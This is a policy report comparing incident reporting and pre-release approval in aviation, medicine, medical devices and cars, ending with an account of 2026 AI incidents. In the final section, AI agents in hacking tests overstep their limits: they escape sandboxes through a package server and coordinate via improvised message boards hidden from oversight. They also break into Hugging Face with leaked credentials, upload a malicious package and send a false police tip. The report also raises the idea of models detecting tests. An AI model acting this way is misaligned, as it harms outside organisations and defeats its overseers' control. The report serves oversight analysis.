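Aviation and nuclear power provide good evidence that regulators who already approve equipment and operators still learn a lot from incident reports. That undermines any claim that approval makes reporting unnecessary. But it doesn't show that reporting would work as well in an industry without licences, and most frontier AI developers are unlicensed.

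### Missing and late reports in medicine

Doctors can report patients' harmful reactions to drugs to a national or regional monitoring system, but they usually don't. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported to the official system. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions had not been reported. In the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

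Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, but still not reliably. In 19 studies of particular drugs and the severe reactions they cause, a median of 85 percent of reactions still went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives an extreme example from Canada, where the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 percent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away.

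Systems for reporting adverse drug reactions are mainly voluntary. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues call under-reporting a major limitation of these systems in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023). They note that an earlier review strongly linked under-reporting to what health professionals know and believe about reporting.

A reporting system that misses 94 percent of events can still be useful if enough events occur. If a drug causes 1,000 unusual reactions, regulators would receive about 60 reports at that rate, which might well be enough to notice a problem. If it causes five, the chance of receiving any report is only about 27 percent. The most dangerous AI incidents are likely to be rare, so regulators couldn't count on a large number of incidents to make up for missing reports.

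Mandatory reporting helps less than one might hope. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice checked whether hospitals report harm to patients. For the more recent review, it examined the records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 events of harm from medical care. It then asked the hospitals what they had done about each event and received answers for 266.

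The hospitals had recorded only 94 of those 266 events in their own systems. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of the 94 to an outside body, and that they reported five. They reported only one of the eight events that they had to report to a state. The unreported events included two that contributed to patients' deaths.

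With only 15 events, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 58 percent, assuming they were a simple random sample. But an earlier review of 293 harmful events found a similar problem. State rules required hospitals to report 35 of them, and they reported three.

Mistakes and confusion seem to explain more of this than dishonesty does. Some hospitals wrongly believed that an infection didn't meet the reporting criteria, and others couldn't work out whether they had reported an event. One hospital thought a patient had arrived with an infection that had in fact developed more than three days later. Medicare can cut payments to hospitals that don't report certain infections, but the penalty has little effect on people who don't realise they have something to report.

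Hospital staff often didn't recognise the harm. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, which covered patients discharged in 2008, found that hospitals' systems had captured only 14 percent of harmful events. Staff hadn't considered another 61 percent reportable. They usually reported events like the remaining 25 percent but hadn't reported these.

Hospitals failed to record about half of harmful events in 2018, down from 86 percent in 2008, but the share of Medicare patients harmed in hospital barely changed, from 27 percent to 25 percent. Better recording may still have reduced harm, because changes in patients and treatments over the decade could have hidden the effect. But any benefit may have been small because hospitals rarely acted on what they recorded. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that they investigated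 few of the recorded events, and that even fewer led to improvements.

Medical device manufacturers have more experience of compulsory reporting. They generally have 30 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in certain ways. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) checked whether manufacturers met this deadline, using 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022.

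According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71 percent of manufacturers' adverse event reports arrived on time. About 600,000, or 13.5 percent, were definitely late, and two-thirds of those arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The remaining 685,000 had missing or invalid dates. The headline figure of 1.2 million late reports includes these, although some may have been on time.

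The late reports included 1,004 about deaths. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 percent of those about the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent of those about low-risk devices. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of all late reports, so a regulator could have greatly reduced late reporting by pursuing a few companies. The study's data did not include events that manufacturers never reported.

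The available reporting rates vary enormously:

| Event | Duty to report | Share reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft hitting wildlife | Mainly voluntary | About 91% | Wei and Heim |
| Harmful drug reactions | Mainly voluntary | Median of 6% | Hazell and Shakir |
| Recorded hospital harm that rules required hospitals to report | Compulsory | 5 of 15 (33%) | HHS OIG |
| Other recorded hospital harm | Voluntary | 7 of 79 (9%) | HHS OIG |

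The two hospital figures cover only events that the hospital already knew about, so they overstate the share of harm that outsiders learn about. Hospitals reported a larger share of events when reporting was compulsory, although the compulsory category also contains more serious events. But voluntary reporting of bird strikes works far better than compulsory reporting of hospital harm. Whether staff notice an event, recognise it as reportable and fear blame for it may matter at least as much as whether the law requires a report.

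### Crash reports for automated cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in certain conditions. The order also covered driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human has to keep watching the road.

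The order avoids some of the problems that hospitals have with definitions. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* explains that companies must report a crash if the technology was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The company doesn't have to decide whether its software was to blame, and it must still report if the system handed control back to the driver just before the crash. California's rule on deceptive AI models, by contrast, depends on how the developer judges the risk.

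Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report after ten days. NHTSA has since relaxed the rules. In 2023 it added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised its definition of when a system counts as "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). Mayer Brown (2025) reports that a further amendment abolished the one-day deadline in June 2025.

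Under the 2025 version, companies have five days to report the most severe crashes and report less severe ones monthly. According to NHTSA, minor crashes involving automated driving systems now have to be reported only if they cause a certain amount of property damage. Two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information about it, and companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes.

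Some of these changes are sensible. A five-day report may be more accurate than one written overnight, and thousands of duplicates would help nobody. Dropping the empty monthly reports is more questionable. Before, a company hiding a crash would have had to declare falsely that it had none. Now a missing report could mean either that the company had no crashes or that it failed to report them. Removing duplicates has a similar drawback, because a second company's report could reveal what the first one left out.

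The order's future has also been uncertain. It was due to expire in April 2026. In 2025 NHTSA said it planned to propose a permanent rule, and in 2026 it asked for comments on extending and modifying the collection of reports. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported the agency and called mandatory incident reporting essential to its safety mission.

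The reports help NHTSA spot patterns and decide which crashes to investigate, but they can't by themselves show which cars are safest. In the first ten months or so, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, of which 273 involved Teslas. But Tesla had far more cars using such systems than most of its rivals, and its cars automatically sent the company data that many other manufacturers didn't collect. Manufacturers that hear about crashes only when customers complain will report fewer of them. The order also doesn't require companies to say how many miles their systems have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Some robotaxi companies publish their mileage voluntarily, which lets researchers compare their crash rates with those of human drivers.

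Counts of AI incidents would have the same weakness. A developer that monitors its models closely might report more incidents than a careless rival and would look worse without some measure of how much people used each model.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

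Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA within a day, as the order required, but left out the dragging, which was the clearest sign of a fault in its software. Its ten-day update also left out the dragging, even though Cruise had video of the whole event.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had also shown it a video that ended before the dragging, and that it learned about the rest from another government agency. Cruise disputed this account of the meeting. On 24 October the department suspended the company's permits to operate driverless cars, saying that the cars endangered the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software.

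A single crash had exposed a flaw in every car in the fleet, and that recall successfully fixed it with an update. The case also suggests that a regulator shouldn't have to rely on one company's account. The truth emerged because more than one agency was involved and a recording existed.

The penalties for incomplete reporting were modest. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal that let it avoid prosecution. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the $2 million total was probably too small to matter much. Losing the state permits was far more damaging. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month, the company cut about a quarter of its staff, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in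 December 2024.

The suspension was possible only because California required a permit to operate driverless cars. As in aviation, licensing gave the regulator its strongest means of punishing a company that wasn't candid. Fear of losing its permit could also tempt a company to hide a crash, but Cruise's lack of candour probably caused it much bigger problems than the crash alone would have.

### What nine industries have in common

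Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that compulsory systems generally cover severe harm, while systems for near misses tend to be voluntary. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, and agencies without enforcement powers usually run those that depend on people's trust.

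This division exists because governments want reports both to learn from failures, which requires candour, and to hold companies responsible, which discourages it. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, and suggest that a government with both aims may need more than one system. The choice matters because a law that covers only severe harm may leave out most of the available information. Near misses far outnumber harmful events, by as much as 300 to one in one estimate from their review.

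Vague definitions cause trouble in several industries. When NHTSA's rules were unclear about which safety-defect documents car manufacturers had to hand over, they denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problem NHTSA had identified. Precise definitions can also create loopholes. Some state laws exempted companies from reporting data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Kesari's research, cited by Wei and Heim, found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole.

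Kesari also found that requiring companies to report breaches to the state attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 percent. This is some of the best evidence that reporting to a regulator can prevent harm, perhaps because companies took more care when they answered to an official who could sue them. But a system designed to make companies fear attorneys general is unlikely to draw many voluntary reports of near misses, unlike NASA's system for aviation.

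Copying a successful reporting system doesn't always work. The Federal Railroad Administration modeled a confidential railway reporting system on ASRS and asked NASA, which runs ASRS, to run it too. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Companies could choose whether to join, whereas any pilot can send a report to ASRS without an employer's consent.

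Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share information about their models. Harm from those models may also be noticed in a hospital, a bank or a school, so many of the people who could report it don't work in the AI industry. Pesticide reporting may be a better precedent in this respect, because farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several government agencies all contribute reports. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes also rely on labour unions to help run them, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

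## What approval before sale has caught and missed in drugs, devices and aircraft

Researchers have followed approved drugs and devices for years after release and can see what reviewers missed. Counting what reviewers caught is much harder, because nobody finds out how much harm a rejected product would have done. It is also hard to separate the effects of approval from those of incident reporting.

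### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain. The law then let a company start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was weak and kept asking for more. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide. She then asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

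Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA identified 17 in the United States, even though Richardson-Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

This is the standard example of approval before sale preventing harm. Kelsey's objections delayed the drug, and the decisive evidence that it caused birth defects came from doctors in countries that had allowed its sale. If a government held back an AI model that wasn't available anywhere else, the delay would produce no such evidence, and reviewers would have to find the danger by testing.

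Later in 1962, Congress changed the law so that companies had to prove a drug was effective as well as safe, and could not sell it until the FDA actively approved it.

### Drugs that passed

The FDA generally wants at least two well-controlled trials before it approves a drug, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) tracked 222 drugs that the agency approved from 2001 through 2010. Scientific American's *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed by Major Safety* reports that 71 of them, or 32 percent, later had a serious safety event, meaning that the drug left the market, or the FDA required its strongest type of warning or issued a public announcement about a new risk. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

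The FDA wasn't necessarily wrong to approve those 71 drugs. Only three left the market, and the rest stayed on sale with better information about their risks. Withdrawals are also uncommon in Canada, where *How safe are new drugs* counted 22 among 528 drugs approved between 1990 and 2009.

The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a safety event. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* found a similar rate in Europe, with warnings or withdrawals for 53 of 185 drugs, but only 17 of the 53 had a warning from all four national regulators it examined. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports a much higher rate, 36 of 52, for cancer drugs that the FDA approved on preliminary evidence, but that figure includes routine additions to the list of precautions. Under a definition like Downing's,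 the count would be at most 12.

Trials miss dangers partly because they are small. Most of the trials behind drug approvals involved fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, according to work the Yale team did before its 2017 study. If none of 1,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 people among a million users. AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale, since a test with thousands of prompts would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

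Drugs that the FDA approved close to its legal deadline were more likely to have safety events later, perhaps because reviewers rushed or because the difficult cases took longest. Drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer problems, perhaps because their evidence was clearer. A deadline for reviewing AI models would limit delay, but officials would need the power to extend it when the evidence was poor.

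### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. In March 2000 Merck finished a large trial comparing Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. According to a Senate hearing record published by GovInfo, patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks, and nearly two years passed before the drug's label changed. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts and that Vioxx only looked dangerous by comparison. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after patients taking it in another trial had more heart attacks and strokes than those taking a placebo.

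David Graham, an FDA scientist, told the Senate that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). He called this estimate extremely conservative because Merck's own trials implied higher risks than the study used to calculate it.

The review before sale missed the danger. The FDA had the results of the first trial in 2000, but it had much less power over a drug on sale than over a new one. Until Congress changed the law in 2007, the agency had to negotiate the wording of a new warning with the manufacturer, and its main alternative was the drastic step of withdrawing approval. An AI regulator that could block releases but not restrict models already in use would have the same problem.

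### The cost of waiting

Approval also does harm by keeping good products from people who need them. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure this harm in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. He found that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 after it. He saw little sign that the law had kept ineffective drugs off the market. He concluded that its net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

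His critics objected that other things had changed as well. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. It found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. On those figures, regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and something else caused the rest of the decline.

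Counting drugs also treats keeping a useless one off the market as a loss. After 1962 the FDA had to check whether the drugs it had approved on safety grounds alone worked. Of about 3,400 products, more than 1,000 lacked good evidence that they did. That is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's view that the market was already removing ineffective drugs. Delay sometimes protected patients too. Britons got several heart drugs years before Americans did, but they also got practolol, which the FDA never approved and which damaged some patients' eyes.

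Later research has concentrated on the speed of review. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency had to meet deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took no more than 56,000. This is good evidence that regulators can improve approval by adding staff, without abolishing it. But the estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, which are far more common than withdrawals. The estimate of benefits draws on sales, which can be a poor guide to a drug's value because harmful drugs such as Vioxx can also sell well.

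How much delay is worthwhile also depends on the product. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug a regulator should accept for different diseases. The usual limit is 2.5 percent, but they put the best limit at about 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and below 2 percent for prostate cancer. By the same logic, one standard for all AI models would be a mistake. Delaying a slightly better office assistant by a few weeks does little harm but also prevents little, whereas a model that could help make a pathogen may justify a much longer wait.

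### Two routes for medical devices

Medical devices seem to offer a direct test of strict review, because American manufacturers reach the market by two main routes, depending on how risky the FDA considers the device. The riskiest devices, such as implantable pacemakers, normally need full approval, which requires a clinical trial. Devices of moderate risk, such as powered wheelchairs, usually need only clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often using laboratory tests alone.

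Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, followed every device that reached the market by either route between 2008 and 2017:

| | Full approval | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 310 | 28,246 |
| Share recalled by the end of 2019 | 27.1% | 10.7% |
| Share with a recall in the most serious category | 5.2% | 0.8% |

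Fully approved devices were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled, and 7.3 times as likely to have a recall of the most serious kind, after adjusting for time on the market. At face value, strict review appears to do more harm than good.

The obvious explanation is that a faulty pacemaker is more dangerous than a faulty wheelchair, whoever reviewed it. Some older figures support this. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* notes that the FDA cleared 228 devices from the highest risk class through the lighter route between 2003 and 2007, only about 2 percent of clearances in those years. Yet devices in that class accounted for 13 of the 80 most serious recalls of cleared devices from 2005 to 2009, or 16 percent. So even among devices that took the same route, the riskiest seem to have been heavily over-represented in serious recalls. The comparison is rough, because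 some recalled devices may have been cleared before 2003.

Raw recall counts can make full approval look safer than it is. *An Analysis of Foot and Ankle Device Recalls* reports that the overwhelming majority of recalls involved cleared devices, and cites this as support for the idea that full approval is safer. But only 24 of the 5,399 orthopaedic devices in Dubin's data had full approval, so almost all recalls would involve cleared devices even if both routes were equally safe.

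The answer also depends on what counts as a device. Manufacturers can modify an approved device many times under its original approval, but a significant change to a cleared device needs a new clearance. An earlier study by Somberg and colleagues counted nearly 6,000 approved devices in nine years, while Dubin and colleagues counted 310 in ten. Dubin's team suspects that the larger figure includes modifications. Somberg's team found that cleared devices were twice as likely as approved ones to have a serious recall, the opposite of Dubin's result. Anyone comparing frequently updated AI models would have the same difficulty deciding what to count.

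Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Regulators watch approved devices more closely, so they may find more of their faults. Bayer withdrew its Essure contraceptive implant after serious safety concerns without formally recalling it. Recall data alone can't show whether strict review makes devices safer. Researchers would need to compare devices of similar risk that took different review routes for reasons unrelated to their safety.

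### What Boeing's regulator didn't know

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft then crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its judgements are harsh, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

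The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in certain conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

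The FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, who were supposed to act for the agency while Boeing paid them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure. An inspector general's report summarised by HSToday later found that the arrangement did not ensure they were adequately independent.

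At least four authorised representatives knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, a result the pilot called "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test, and Boeing had no legal duty to do so.

The approval process also gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 MAX aircraft, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with that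 decision.

In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

A cockpit alert on the Boeing 737 MAX was supposed to warn pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it didn't work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the first crash.

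### Between the two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out that the crew should cut power to the system that moved the tail, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had cut the power. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, fought MCAS more than 20 times and crashed into the sea. A complete report of the earlier flight might have prevented the crash.

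After the crash, the FAA knew that a bad sensor reading had made MCAS push the nose down. On 7 November it issued emergency instructions reminding pilots how to respond if the tail's stabilizer moved on its own, but an FAA manager had removed the only mention of MCAS. The agency later explained that an unfamiliar name could have confused crews in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked.

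In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a software fix, the Boeing 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, which officials expected by July 2019.

The analysis's own numbers make the decision look less reckless. The 15 crashes it projected over 30 years, or one every two years, were for a planned fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and fewer than 400 were in service. If the risk was proportional to fleet size, the chance of another crash before July was only about 2 percent. But the analysis assumed that just one in 100 pilots would respond wrongly. By then, a bad sensor was known to have triggered MCAS on two flights. One had crashed, and the other had survived with the help of an extra pilot. Two flights are too few to establish a failure rate,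 but if half of all crews responded wrongly instead of 1 percent, the same arithmetic would predict about one crash before July.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Review and disclosure both failed here. The FAA approved a system it didn't understand, partly because Boeing withheld information. After an accident revealed the flaw, the agency had the information and the legal power to ground the fleet, but it trusted an optimistic estimate of how pilots would behave. Boeing and the FAA both later concluded that the gaps in MCAS testing had broken no FAA rules. For an AI regulator, the most worrying part may be that the same agency handled both stages, which gave it a motive to believe that its original approval had been sound.

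### American and European cars

Cars are the closest existing case for contrasting approval before sale with reliance on reports afterward. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA tests some cars after they go on sale, and manufacturers must report safety defects and recall the affected vehicles. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and that approval is valid in every member state.

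Both governments write detailed safety standards for cars in advance and can require recalls. They differ mainly in who checks that a new design complies. Frontier AI has no comparable standards, so copying the American system would require writing them first.

Each system has had serious failures. Some General Motors employees knew for about a decade of a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. The company recalled 2.6 million cars over it in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA had received complaints and crash data years earlier but decided not to open an investigation.

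European regulators approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while the tests lasted. American regulators also missed the software, even though carmakers there need government approval for emissions before sale, an exception to the usual self-certification. Independent researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model that can detect a test could mislead its reviewers in a similar way.

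Approval before sale may explain little of the difference in road death rates between the United States and the European Union. In 2019 about 11 people per 100,000 died on the roads in the United States, compared with about 5 in the European Union. Americans drive much more and use larger vehicles, and the two places also differ in speed limits, road design, seat-belt use and drink-driving. In Canada, manufacturers certify their own cars, as they do in the United States, yet the death rate in 2019 was also about 5 per 100,000.

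In *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles*, Flannagan and colleagues (2015) used crash data from both regions to try to measure the effect of the vehicles themselves more directly. Cars built to European rules protected people better in frontal and side crashes, while cars built to American rules protected them better in rollovers. These differences reflect what the standards require as well as who checks compliance, so they don't isolate the effect of approval. There is no good evidence that either system of checking saves more lives.

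### Evidence that companies produce only for a regulator

Approval can make products safer even if the regulator never rejects one. Drug companies pay for large controlled trials mainly because they can't sell a drug without them. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, usually because the company drops them before the regulator rules on them. Most are dropped because they don't work well enough or won't make money, but some turn out to be dangerous. Nobody knows how many of the dangerous ones companies would have sold without a regulator, so this benefit is as hard to measure as the value of the drugs that regulation discouraged companies from developing.

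Approval requirements helped produce even the evidence against Vioxx. Merck ran the first trial to support a claim that the drug was gentler on the stomach, and the second to see whether it could prevent growths in the colon. It needed the FDA's permission to advertise either benefit. The danger would probably have been hard to detect from doctors' reports, because heart attacks are common among older people and a doctor who sees one has little reason to blame a painkiller.

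*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, argues for a reporting system for AI partly because many risks may appear only after release. The drug record supports that point, but Vioxx also shows why reports can't replace experiments. If AI made a common harm such as fraud or a mental health crisis slightly more common, individual incident reports might never reveal the increase.

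A regulator has to demand good evidence to get it. Even full approval of a medical device can rest on weak studies. Only 27 percent of the studies behind approved cardiovascular devices assigned patients to treatments at random, according to research cited by Dubin's team. Boeing had the simulator result that the FAA needed, but the approval process did not require the company to share it. The House committee concluded that the company's silence "argues strongly for a disclosure requirement". A law on pre-release review of AI could require developers to give reviewers the results of all their relevant safety tests, including those that went badly.

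## The AI incidents of 2026 and how they came to light

Several of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing how well their models could hack. The tests used agents, which are models that can run programs and take many steps by themselves. The agents were supposed to stay in closed environments, but some broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

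| Incident | Timing | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Break-in 11–13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July. | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown party on 16 July. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. |
| Anthropic models enter outside systems during cybersecurity tests (four incidents) | Three happened months before Anthropic found them in late July. | Anthropic disclosed the four between 30 July and 9 September. |
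| OpenAI agents target RubyGems, a public registry of software packages | May | Outside security researchers published an account on 11 September. |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach. | Public by 23 September |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | During a test run by an outside lab | Google confirmed it in September, nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. |
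| Anthropic model submits 20 visa applications through a live government form | During testing | Anthropic told the State Department, and the case was public by October. |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Sent in July, detected in late September | Anthropic's discovery reached the police in early October. |

Fischer and Presta describe the Australian and Google cases, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes the RubyGems case. OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another incident, in which a pre-release OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI disclosed that escape on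 20 July.

No American law clearly required a developer to disclose any of these events. The public first learned of three of the seven events in the table from the victim or outside researchers, or only after a journalist asked.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four break-ins by the company's models. The models' instructions described the test as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

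### From a message board to a break-in

The Hugging Face case is the best documented. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, including material that developers use to test their models. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company had switched off some of the safeguards it uses on its public products to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no internet access, but it could fetch software from an internal package server. The agents escaped the sandbox through that server.

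The first signs of trouble came during training on 8 May, when OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent an impossible task. It had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. The agent kept trying and attacked the package server to get online, but the attack failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then.

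On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the server. Staff then discovered how much control the agents had, took the server offline and blocked the routes they had used. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

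A day later the agents had a new message board, this time made of folder names. On 9 July one of them got past the network controls through another unknown flaw, and on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

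Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

A different attack triggered OpenAI's alarm on 19 July. Agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and staff investigating this found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and on 20 July the companies realised they were probably looking at the same event.

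OpenAI noticed that something was wrong eight days after the first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and told the public two days later. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only that two-day delay.

A duty to report near misses might have helped more. Staff confirmed the takeover of the package server on 5 July. If such a duty had covered it, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in, under the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois have adopted, but not until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, under California's 15-day deadline.

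A regulator would have struggled to do anything useful in three days. A compulsory report would more likely have helped by requiring someone at OpenAI to explain in writing what the agents were doing. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or grasp the importance of the agents' communication. The report might have brought that information to them before testing resumed, although a careless one could have described the incident as a server outage.

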